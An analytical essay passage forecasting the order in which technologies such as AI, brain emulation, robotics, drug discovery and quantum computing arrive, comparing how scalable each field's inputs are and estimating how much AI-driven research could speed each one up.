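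The two middle predictions matter most for the order in which technologies arrive. Benson and Magee expected neural-network computing and brain scanning to improve at almost the same rate. AI chips have recently gained 49% a year in performance per dollar, a k of 40%, almost exactly as predicted. But the compute needed for a given ability has also been falling about sixfold a year, according to Ho and colleagues. Together, these trends make a given ability about nine times cheaper each year, a k of roughly 220%. By contrast, the amount of data researchers can record from living neurons has grown by only about 30% a year.

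The comparison is a little unfair, because the brain scanning patents mostly concerned medical scanners and the neural network patents included chips modelled on the brain. Still, someone using these predictions in 2015 would have had no reason to expect AI to outpace brain emulation.

Recent work has concentrated on better forecasts. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of research on trends in cost and performance. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how widely technologies will spread, assuming that adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It gives a 90% chance that solar panels will supply between 18,000 and 290,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, and wind between 4,000 and 17,000. Solar, which has the smaller units, is therefore very likely to supply more energy than wind, but the top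 of its range is 16 times the bottom.

### Improving a technology and making it work

These studies measure how fast existing technologies improve, and none measures how long a technology that doesn't exist yet takes to work for the first time. A technology enters the data only after people have sold it, patented it or recorded its performance for years, so technologies that never worked are mostly absent. The arrival formula needs the distance to the goal as well as the rate of improvement, and patents give no information about that distance.

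In atomically precise manufacturing, the experience curve for Drexler's tiny, identical arms can't start until somebody has built the first one, even though the arms should be the most promising product of all when judged by unit size.

The studies also measure complexity and unit size, which overlap with scalable inputs but are not the same. Software has few unwanted interactions between parts, costs almost nothing to copy, lets developers test changes quickly, and runs on computers that other industries pay for. It would do well under any of these explanations, so its success can't show which of them is right.

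Technologies that score well on one property and badly on another, such as hybrid corn, would be more informative. Breeders can plant as many test plots as they can afford, all at once, but must wait for the plants to grow before they learn anything. Corn had the lowest measured rate of the thirty technologies, at 1.2% a year, which fits the idea that serial time holds a field back. The low rate may equally reflect a limit on how much corn an acre of land can produce. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to identify the bottleneck in each of many technologies, record how fast its supply was growing, and only then look at how fast the technology improved.

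## Was it the inputs, or money, luck and hindsight?

Nobody has done such a study, so the case for scalable inputs still depends heavily on the example of AI, and other explanations also fit AI's lead. AI had far more money than rival technologies, and its developers could sell products long before they had built anything like a human mind. Luck could also have played a part, since deep learning, the training of large neural networks, happened to work. The explanation could also be a product of hindsight, since people can always find a reason for an outcome they already know.

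### Money

Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on compute and infrastructure. Funding aimed specifically at brain emulation, a field of fewer than 500 people, probably comes to a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Anyone who knew only these figures would expect AI to be far ahead, whether or not its inputs scaled.

But AI began to pull ahead while its experiments were still cheap. AlexNet's inventors used two gaming cards in 2012, and OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. In roughly the same years, the Human Brain Project spent €600 million without producing a simulated human brain. These figures understate AI's financial advantage, since gamers had already paid for the chips' development and large companies were paying AI researchers' salaries. Even so, lack of money can't be the whole reason emulation fell behind in that decade.

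Scalable inputs may also be the reason the money came. With scaling laws, AI developers could promise investors that ten times the compute would reduce a model's prediction error by a predictable amount. A neuroscientist who asked for ten times the budget couldn't promise anything comparable. If this persuaded investors, money did cause AI's lead, but scalable inputs attracted the money. Comparing only fields with equal budgets would then underestimate the effect of scalable inputs, because part of that effect is to raise budgets. If investors would have paid anyway, out of excitement or fear of missing out, money is a separate cause.

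To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much faster each field moves when its budget grows. If money alone explains the lead, doubling the budget should speed up every field by about the same proportion, and AI is ahead because its budget doubled more times. If inputs explain it, a doubling should produce much more progress in AI than in emulation. Past budgets can't settle the question directly, because funding leads to success but success also attracts funding. Researchers need cases in which money arrived for some unrelated reason, such as a war, a bequest or a politician's enthusiasm. The Human Brain Project and the Canadian government's grant to CBN Nano Technologies come fairly close, and both produced less than their backers had hoped. But these are only two cases, and either organisation may have spent its money badly.

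If a donor had given them an AI-sized budget in 2012, emulation researchers could probably have mapped a whole mouse brain by now. Even the Wellcome Trust's older estimate of the cost is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a year. But the researchers still couldn't have recorded every neuron in a living mouse, because light doesn't reach most of them. So money probably explains much of the delay in mapping brains, but much less of the delay in understanding how they work.

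### Products, luck and hindsight

AI developers can sell partial success. People will pay for speech recognition that works fairly well or a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes, but nobody will pay for a tenth of a brain emulation or for 18 carbon atoms in an X. On this explanation, AI leads because each stage of the work helped to pay for the next. That fits recent years well, now that AI companies earn billions of dollars from customers. It is less convincing for the 2010s, when search and advertising paid for much of the research, although neural networks were already improving those products.

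The case for luck is that cheap chips were available to every kind of AI research, and most kinds did not produce general intelligence with them. Running hand-written language rules on faster machines did not produce a system like ChatGPT. Bostrom had good reasons in 1998 to doubt that backpropagation would scale, and nobody could have proved him wrong at the time. If large neural networks had stopped improving at the size of GPT-2, people might now be explaining why AI was bound to disappoint.

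Scalable inputs make this kind of luck more likely because they allow more attempts. If each idea has one chance in a thousand of being the right one, a field that tests ten ideas has a 1% chance of finding it, while a field that tests a thousand has a 63% chance. But more attempts help only if a working method exists, so someone who knew in 2010 that chips would become cheap and plentiful would still have needed to guess that some learnable method could use them.

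Hindsight is a more general problem. With four main candidates, a random guess would have picked AI a quarter of the time. So even if a theory implied that AI was certain to win, AI's win raises the theory's odds against a random guess by only a factor of four. It raises them less against the explanations based on money and products, which also predict that AI would win. And if people had compared the four technologies on ten unrelated properties, each with a one-in-four chance of putting AI at the top, AI would have had a 94% chance of coming top on at least one.

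The best way to tell whether the inputs mattered is to study more contests between technologies, especially technologies that are alike in most respects. Comparisons within one field keep the scientists, methods and funding sources roughly the same, which makes it easier to see what the inputs contribute.

### DNA sequencing and new drugs

The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of DNA sequencing at the centres it funds since 2001. In its data, the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to around $1,000 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, as Moore's Law would suggest, it would have fallen only to about $70,000.

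Sequencing suddenly began to outpace Moore's Law in January 2008, when the centres changed machines. The old method read fragments of 500 to 600 bases (the letters of DNA), and a laboratory needed about 33 million fragments to cover a genome six times over. The new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time and had to cover the genome 30 times, which took roughly a billion fragments. Sequencing still became much cheaper, because the new machines read millions of fragments in parallel. The chemistry still adds one base at a time, but it does so on every fragment at once.

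NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals and instruments, but exclude technology development and most of the later analysis. From 2008 on, they are also based on laboratories fitting their fragments to an already assembled human genome. As a result, the figures make the fall in cost look somewhat larger than it was for a whole research project. Still, sequencing is wet-lab work, and its cost fell faster than that of computing.

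Drug discovery, by contrast, became less productive. Scannell reports in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States for each billion dollars the industry spent on research, adjusted for inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's Law in 2012, spelling "Moore" backwards. The industry still usually had 20 to 30 approvals a year, but it spent vastly more to get them.

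The history of drug discovery is strong evidence against explaining AI's lead by money and products alone, because drug companies had plenty of both. In the early 1960s their profits were about twice their research spending, and rising profits paid for larger research budgets for decades. Many of their inputs also became far cheaper, including sequencing, chemical screening and computer-aided design. If money, saleable products and cheap inputs were enough, drug discovery should have accelerated.

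Scannell gives two main reasons why it didn't. The first is that old drugs are good and cheap. When a patent expires, the drug's price often falls to about a tenth of what it was, and a new drug for the same disease has to be better than a cheap one that already works. Companies therefore move to diseases that have resisted earlier research, such as advanced Alzheimer's. The task has become harder for reasons that have little to do with inputs.

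The second reason concerns a bottleneck. Before testing a drug in people, researchers test it in animals, cells or computer models, and for many of the remaining diseases these tests are poor guides to what happens in patients. Testing more chemicals helps surprisingly little. Suppose that researchers score many candidates and pick the highest, and that both the scores and the real effects follow a bell curve:

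| Candidates tested | Expected score of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

The expected real effect of the chosen drug is this number multiplied by the correlation between the test and the effect in patients. With a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected effect from 0.75 to 1.16 standard deviations. A test with a correlation of 0.46 would achieve the same with the original 100. Scannell argues that companies have too little reason to develop such tests, because once a trial has publicly shown that a treatment works, competitors can use the discovery without paying for the disease model that led to it.

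The decline stopped around 2010, and annual approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell attributes this partly to genetics, which has helped researchers build good models of rare diseases with simple genetic causes. Cheap sequencing therefore helped where it relieved the bottleneck. But each of these drugs has fewer eligible patients, and the improvement has been modest. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), which analysed more than 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, estimates that a novel drug costs over $3.5 billion. It finds that efficiency has stabilised without a sustained recovery, mainly because so many drugs still fail in late trials.

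Comparing drug development with sequencing is partly unfair, because a sequencing centre repeats the same job while a drug company has to find something new each time. Making a known drug, which is also repeated work, has become cheap too. Even so, the two records show that "laboratory" and "computer" are the wrong categories. Sequencing scaled because engineers learned to run the slow chemistry on millions of fragments at once and could check the result within days. Drug companies can also run many trials at once, but they may wait years to learn whether a treatment works, and poor tests give them too little guidance about which treatments to try.

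### Selecting embryos for intelligence

Embryo selection benefits directly from cheap sequencing, but its final step is much slower than that of drug discovery. To predict intelligence, researchers compare the DNA and test scores of very many adults and estimate how much each genetic difference contributes. The adults already exist, so researchers can improve the predictions quickly by recruiting more of them. Parents can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted score.

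The table of candidates also applies to embryos. Radar Digital reported a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents who choose the highest gain about half of it, or seven points, over choosing at random. With 100 embryos they would gain about 12 points, and with 1,000 about 15. These gains assume that the predictions are right, and most couples have far fewer than 100 embryos. Better predictions would raise all the figures in proportion.

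To get much larger gains, people would have to repeat the selection over several generations. A programme that began in 2026 and waited 25 years between generations would make its second selection in 2051 and its third in 2076. AI developers who released one new model a year would make fifty improvements in the same 50 years, each informed by the last.

This is the clearest example of serial time among the four technologies, but the argument rests on arithmetic, since nobody has attempted such a programme. Law and public opinion might stop it even if children grew up in a year. Part of the delay might also be avoidable. Scientists have bred mice from eggs and sperm made from stem cells. If they could do this safely with human cells, a laboratory could in principle run several generations of selection in dishes within a few years. The final generation would still need about two decades to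 become adult researchers.

### Language models and robots

Robotics allows a closer comparison because its developers use the same chips as language-model developers and often start from the same kinds of model, but they lack a store of ready-made data. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) credits AI's recent advance largely to vast amounts of training data and asks whether robotics can follow the same course.

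The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest collection of movements recorded by people steering robots remotely amounted to about one year. Internet video doesn't fill the gap, because it is very hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from flat pictures, and video doesn't record the commands a robot would need.

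Goldberg's remark that collecting enough data would take 100,000 years at the current rate assumes that collection never speeds up, the same mistake Xu and Shulman found in Hanson's forecast for AI. Collection has sped up greatly. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports that the company Generalist AI had gathered more than 270,000 hours of data on handling real objects, or about 31 years' worth. Developers would need about 3,200 times as much to reach 100,000 years. By the arrival formula, that takes five years if the total grows fivefold a year, and 31 years if it grows by 30% a year.

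Much of the increase came from making collection cheaper. A person can do a task by hand with a camera-equipped gripper that costs a few hundred dollars, instead of steering a robot. In one project, three people recorded 1,400 demonstrations this way in 30 places in 12 person-hours. For a well-known dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year recording 76,000 demonstrations by steering robots remotely. Gripper recordings leave out the robot's own arm, and usually the forces involved, so developers still need some data from real robots.

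Paying collectors $20 an hour to record 100,000 years of data would cost about $18 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year. About 440,000 people working full time could do it in a year. Hiring them would be a huge undertaking, but they would be easier to find than scientists because folding towels with a gripper doesn't require a doctorate. Robot data may therefore be more scalable than Goldberg's comparison suggests, though people's time won't get cheaper the way chips do.

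It is also unclear how much data robots need. Goldberg counted reading and viewing time, and by that measure robots are 100,000 years of experience short. The AI researcher Yann LeCun instead counted the information that reaches the eyes. Scientific American quotes his estimate that a four-year-old child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models.

Several recent experiments suggest that data is the bottleneck. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers. In smaller tests with up to 20,000 hours, the company varied the amount of data and model size separately. More data made the model's predicted movements considerably more accurate, while a larger model helped less. *UniWAM* (2026) reports that average task completion rose from 0.35 with 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 with 5,000 hours, about seven percentage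 points per doubling, and was still rising.

The variety of training data matters as well as the amount. *Physical AI* describes a study in which robots coped better with unfamiliar places after training in more places, but more demonstrations in the same places eventually stopped helping. A company therefore can't rely on recording the same kitchen for longer. The monograph also warns that the evidence doesn't yet establish a general scaling law for robots, or a reliable link between a model's loss and its success at real tasks.

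By late 2026 robots could do useful work, but much less reliably than language models could write software. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds, and finished the whole task in 56% of trials. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour did so in 9%. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also describes a robot that learned to walk through cluttered homes from human video, without any robot demonstrations.

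Sales are growing, although many of the machines entertain or greet people. Manufacturers shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the year to that point, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes a plan to put up to 1,000 robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed. Black (2026) notes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that the robots' real abilities are hard to judge because people often operate them by remote control in promotional videos.

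Some roboticists think more data is the wrong answer. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and that LeCun thinks the methods that worked for language don't work for robots. The article also says that today's best robots are highly likely to fail at tasks outside their training data. Figure's jump from 9% to 56% is some evidence that more data helps, though the company reported the result itself and nearly half of the trials were still unfinished.

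Language and robotics differ in other ways too. A robot has to act in real time with parts that wear out, and its mistakes are harder to undo than a chatbot's. A better comparison is between two skills within robotics. Developers now routinely train robots to walk entirely in simulation, and the results usually transfer to real machines. Handling objects typically requires some real data, because grip depends on friction and tiny deformations, which simulators reproduce badly. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

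Walking and handling objects use similar motors, chips and learning methods, often in the same robot. Walking has advanced further, and developers can generate its training data in simulation, whereas they have to collect data for handling. This is some of the best evidence for the claim about inputs, because neither a lack of money nor the success of deep learning explains the difference. Handling may simply be harder, but some handling tasks are also easier to simulate than others. Simulated practice works best for tasks such as grasping, where the outcome depends mostly on shape, and worst for tasks where contact forces matter.

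### Protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and biologists tried for decades to predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold did this in 2020, after training on structures from laboratories, most importantly those in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that dates from 1971. AlphaFold relied on this laboratory work even though its accuracy made it the standard example of computation overtaking such work. BioRN quotes John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team: "Public data were essential to the development of AlphaFold."

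Each structure in the bank began as a real sample. In the most common method, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. In the early decades, a single structure could take years. The bank reached 10,000 structures in 1999 and 100,000 in 2014, and now has more than 230,000. Researchers shared their structures partly because journals came to require it.

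A 2017 Rutgers University analysis, described in RCSB PDB's *Impact*, estimated that reproducing the Protein Data Bank's contents would cost $12 billion. A later estimate of more than $20 billion assumed $100,000 for each of over 200,000 structures, and RCSB PDB's newest figure is more than $23 billion. These figures estimate replacement cost rather than what laboratories actually spent. DeepMind did not pay directly for any of the work, which governments, charities and companies had funded for other reasons.

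In the arrival formula, slow growth in an input hardly matters if the present supply is already large enough. The Protein Data Bank's stock of laboratory structures grows slowly, by nearly 10% a year, so it takes about seven years to double. A forecast based only on growth rates would have put protein prediction far behind language. AlphaFold and the early language models both benefited from a stock that other people had built up for their own purposes.

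More computing power is a poor substitute for the right training examples. AlphaFold 3 can model how proteins interact with other molecules, including drugs, but the public data bank contains too few examples of the interactions that interest drug companies. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reports that several large companies therefore agreed to train a similar model on thousands of structures from their private collections. Sharing the laboratory results they already had was the quickest way for them to get more.

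A drug company also cannot learn from a protein's predicted shape whether a treatment will help patients. Scannell notes that computing has helped most with the parts of drug discovery that rarely limit its speed. To repeat AlphaFold's success with drugs, developers would need a comparable archive of reliable results from human bodies, and much of the published evidence is too inconsistent to use. Brain emulation researchers likewise have no large archive of wiring maps matched to recordings from the same brains.

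## What order does the claim predict once AI does much of the research?

More funding increases the number of skilled researchers only slowly, but if AI can do their work, chips can supply the labour instead. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one copy of a leading model takes 8 to 16 H100 processors. The 40 million processors forecast for the end of 2026 could run between 2.5 million and 5 million copies at once.

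A forecaster would then have to rank technologies by how much they depend on inputs that are still scarce. A field that lacked only researchers should speed up enormously, while one that has to wait for animals to grow or for builders to finish a reactor would speed up much less.

### The evidence from AI research

AI companies are the first to have tried this on a large scale. METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, based on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The finding still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had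 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. The earlier estimates were yearly gains of sixfold from methods and fivefold from training compute. On a natural logarithmic scale, these add 1.79 and 1.61 to the growth of effective compute, for a total of 3.40. To double that total while training compute grows at its old rate, methods must add 5.19, or 2.9 times as much as before.

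If better methods depend equally on labour and experimental compute, and only labour increases, labour has to grow 8.4-fold (2.9 squared) to match a 2.9-fold increase in both. Cotra's range at this step is four- to ninefold. She raises her estimate to about tenfold because researchers who work faster also use up the easy improvements faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

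The required labour is much smaller if the researchers also received more chips. With the exponents in Tadepalli's formula, a 2.9-fold gain in methods takes 6.9 times the labour if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only 2.2 times if experimental compute is four times what it would otherwise have been. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

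OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

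The company's researchers were also running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures the agents' running time, not their discoveries. People at the company still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

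Judgement may be the last part of research labour that chips supply. METR has asked models to design new tests of AI, and the staff who scored the tests considered none of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such skills are hard to train because no program can mark them quickly.

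### Can the speed-up feed on itself?

Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Whether this loop accelerates depends on how fast improvements become harder to find. Davidson describes a common way to measure this, with a ratio called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling its efficiency also doubles the research it does each month. In a simple model, each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last. If the first took six months, an infinite series of doublings would take about 20 months in total, though physical limits would stop it at some point. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress slows down.

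This calculation leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If progress depends on labour raised to the power 0.55, as Tadepalli assumes, and experimental compute is fixed, r must exceed about 1.8 for the doublings to speed up. A measured r of 1.5 would therefore imply runaway progress in the model without experimental compute and a slowdown in the model that includes it.

Before the recent evidence, forecasters were sceptical of a large acceleration. In a 2025 METR pilot survey, eight specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow at least three times as fast as it had between 2018 and 2024. Ten superforecasters gave 8%. Supposing that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, and the specialists barely changed theirs. Both groups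 doubted that growth in physical compute would speed up much. The sample was very small, and the doubling at Anthropic is less than the threefold acceleration the survey asked about.

### Mathematics and the price of checking

Mathematical research doesn't require microscopes, factories or animals. If a model writes its proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check them, so developers can train the model with reinforcement learning on millions of problems. DeepMind used this method for AlphaProof. In 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Some problems took minutes to solve, and others took up to three days. AI systems have since proved new theorems.

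Mathematics is the clearest case of a field whose remaining inputs nearly all scale. If the claim about inputs is right, mathematics and software should speed up more than chemistry, and chemistry more than medicine. But checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving, so even in mathematics people may still have to choose the questions.

### What remains scarce

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what still limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions lack data, as in particle physics, where theorists need results from experiments that nobody has run. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws, customs and physics rule out some shortcuts. Amodei still expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time. He predicts that biology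 could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, about a tenfold speed-up.

A small calculation shows why the gain varies so much between fields. Suppose a project needs n rounds, each with h months of thinking and e months of experiment, and AI makes the thinking a times faster. Then

total time = n × (h/a + e)

A project with 20 rounds, each with one month of thinking and two months of experiments, takes 60 months. Making the thinking ten times faster cuts this to 42 months, a speed-up of only 1.4 times. If each experiment took a day instead, the same change would make the project nearly eight times faster.

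Besides thinking faster, AI might choose better experiments and halve the number of rounds, which would cut the project from 42 months to 21. If simulations replaced three-quarters of the original rounds, it would take 10.5 months. The most important question about a slow field is therefore how many of its experiments are necessary, which researchers often learn only by doing them.

AI could also make the physical inputs more plentiful. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories, and finally nanotechnology takes over much of the production. They think the robot economy might double in about a year at first, and faster later. Instruments, chips and power stations would become scalable inputs too, but only after the first robot factories existed. An explosion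 in software could come much sooner because nothing physical has to be built first.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and organisations take decades to reorganise around a general-purpose technology, however quickly it improves. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods, which took about forty years. This argument is stronger for hospitals and power grids than for an AI company's own research, where the inventors are also the users and need few permits. That difference is another reason to expect AI research to speed up first.

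METR's survey recorded a similar disagreement. Its specialists gave a median chance of more than 18% to each of several extreme events, including world energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters gave less than 0.5%, citing technical and physical barriers as well as human intervention.

### Laboratories without people

An automated laboratory uses robots to mix, heat and measure samples, and a program to choose what to try next. It replaces technicians as well as scientists, so it could make experiments much more scalable. The published results are promising but narrow.

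In 2025 Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system that collected at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. Earlier systems waited for each reaction to settle before measuring it, which could take up to an hour. The new one kept the chemicals flowing and measured them every half-second. This shortened each trial, but the method works only for chemistry that can run in a thin tube.

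In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory that made proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested about 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of making a protein by 40%. A laboratory that could test only 100 mixtures per round would have needed 360 rounds to test as many. People still had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedures.

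An earlier project shows how a laboratory can scale up its experiments without scaling up its ability to judge the results. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reanalysed the data and argued that the lab had made no new materials, and that its mistaken claims were partly due to errors in the software's analysis of X-ray measurements.

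Simulation can replace some experiments. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and its laboratories have since maintained the weapons with computer models and smaller experiments. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a program in simulation to control the hot plasma in a fusion device, and it worked in the real machine. Both groups had well-tested equations, and the weapons scientists also had decades of measurements to check their models against. Biologists usually have neither, but in 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration still announced a plan to replace animal tests of some antibody drugs with methods that include computer models.

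### How soon could brain emulation follow general AI?

The most detailed attempt to apply this reasoning to one technology is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. It supposes that general AI arrived tomorrow and asks how long a human emulation would still take. AI would trace the neurons and plan the experiments at almost no cost, which leaves three main physical steps:

| Step | Estimated time | What takes the time |
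|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons work and change with experience | 3–12 months | Two to four batches of neurons, each of which takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, comparing the emulation with real behaviour and correcting mistakes |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation and imaging |

The estimates add up to between 7 and 20 months. The essay gives about six months as a very optimistic figure and more than a year as a more realistic one.

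The first step is the most uncertain. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for these changes might resemble a person who has been on a drug for a long time, because drugs and small genetic differences can noticeably change people's moods and learning.

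To find the rules, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then destroy them to measure what had changed. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements they would need. They could also simulate the molecules at each connection, but with current methods one simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. If simulation became ten times cheaper every year, it would take three or four years to match the price of the experiments. AI could shorten that time by inventing better algorithms, but it could do little to make neurons mature faster.

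The timetable also assumes that manufacturers can supply the microscopes. A three-month scan would need about 64,000, and factories currently make only a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. They would have to increase output several hundredfold to build that many during six months of work on neurons. The essay describes 16,000 microscopes as a modest industrial undertaking because the design is fairly simple, but a shortage of lasers or cameras could easily add a year.

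Failures would add more time. The midpoints of the three ranges are 7.5, 3 and 3 months. If each step has a 70% chance of working on each attempt, the expected total is 19 months when researchers repeat only the step that failed, and about 24 months when a failed mouse test sends them back to the neurons. The 70% is invented, but some delay of this kind is likely because a scan destroys the brain, and researchers who had recorded the wrong molecules would have to start again with another brain.

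Checking the result may be the hardest step to speed up. A mouse test that lasts a few weeks can't show whether an emulated person would have the same character after a year. Researchers might also want to test monkeys first. The essay's summary puts emulation "several years after AGI", which seems easier to defend than the shorter estimates in its main text.

It could also be too pessimistic. The essay argues that even a superintelligence is unlikely to find a much better way to scan a brain, because it would have to extract petabytes of information (millions of gigabytes) from features about 15 nanometres across. This requirement rules out using today's scanners on living people, but it is weaker evidence about methods nobody has thought of yet. Expansion microscopy was once such a method.

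Funding the field now would barely alter this timetable. By the essay's estimate, ten years of work by everyone in the field before general AI would save only about two months afterwards, because AI would quickly redo most of it. An emulation would also need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 processors, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and would run at no more than about five times human speed. Emulation could therefore arrive soon after general AI and still change the economy very little.

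### A forecasting procedure

The same reasoning can be written as a procedure for any technology:

1. Define what counts as arrival, then list every input needed to get there.
2. Find the input that will be scarcest once AI does most of the thinking.
3. Estimate how much more of it the field needs and how fast the supply is growing, then use the arrival formula.
4. Add the serial time that remains even with unlimited money.
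5. Ask whether AI could replace the scarce input, or reduce the amount needed, and repeat the calculation.

A mouse connectome is the easiest case. Once AI has taken over the proofreading, imaging is the scarcest input. Eighty of the fastest electron microscopes could finish the imaging in a year, and the chemistry would add weeks. At today's prices, the microscopes would cost between $40 million and $800 million. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that researchers expect to need another 10 to 15 years. That is much longer than this calculation suggests, partly because no one has bought that many microscopes.

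Quantum computers are a better example of the fifth step. Here, arrival means a machine that can break a common form of encryption by factoring a 2,048-bit number. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million by improving the algorithm and the error correction. Over roughly the same period, Google's best-known chips went from 53 qubits to 105.

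At that rate of growth, the hardware would need about 70 years to reach a million qubits. But the number of qubits required was halving every 1.4 years. If both trends continued, the hardware would meet the requirement in about 14 years, or in between five and six if AI made the theoretical work three times faster. These figures are only illustrative, because Google was mainly trying to make its qubits more reliable, other designs have many more of them, and the requirement can't keep halving forever. Still, they show that a technology made of physical parts can benefit greatly from faster theoretical work.

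Forecasting when robots will arrive requires separate estimates of when they will be skilled enough and when there will be enough of them. Developers could have enough handling data in about five years if the supply kept growing fivefold annually. Factories would then have to build the robots, because AI can write the software once and copy it to every robot, but each one needs its own motors. If shipments of humanoids doubled every year from the present 38,000 or so, they would take more than 11 years to reach 100 million a year.

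AI can improve the design and control of a fusion reactor, but someone still has to build it, run it and find out how its walls withstand years of neutron bombardment. Construction of ITER, the international reactor in France, began in 2010, and under its 2024 schedule it will not run on the fuel a power station would use until 2039. Private companies plan to move much faster. Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in 2024 that it would open a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s.

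Atomically precise manufacturing is the hardest to place in the order, because nobody knows how many generations of machines lie between a probe that places 18 atoms and a device that can build a copy of itself. AI could design the molecules and simulate their reactions, but if there were five generations and each took a year to build and test, building and testing them one after another would alone take five years.

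The table assumes that AI does most of the research from now on, that funding is generous, and that no government forbids the work:

| Technology | What counts as arrival | Scarcest input | Shortest serial time | Years to arrival (all guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome | One complete, checked map | Microscope time | A few months | 1–4 |
| General-purpose robots | Reliable at most household and warehouse tasks in unfamiliar places | Data on handling objects, then factory output | 1 year (guess) | 2–8 |
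| Large quantum computer | Factors a 2,048-bit number | Reliable qubits | 2 years (guess) | 3–10 |
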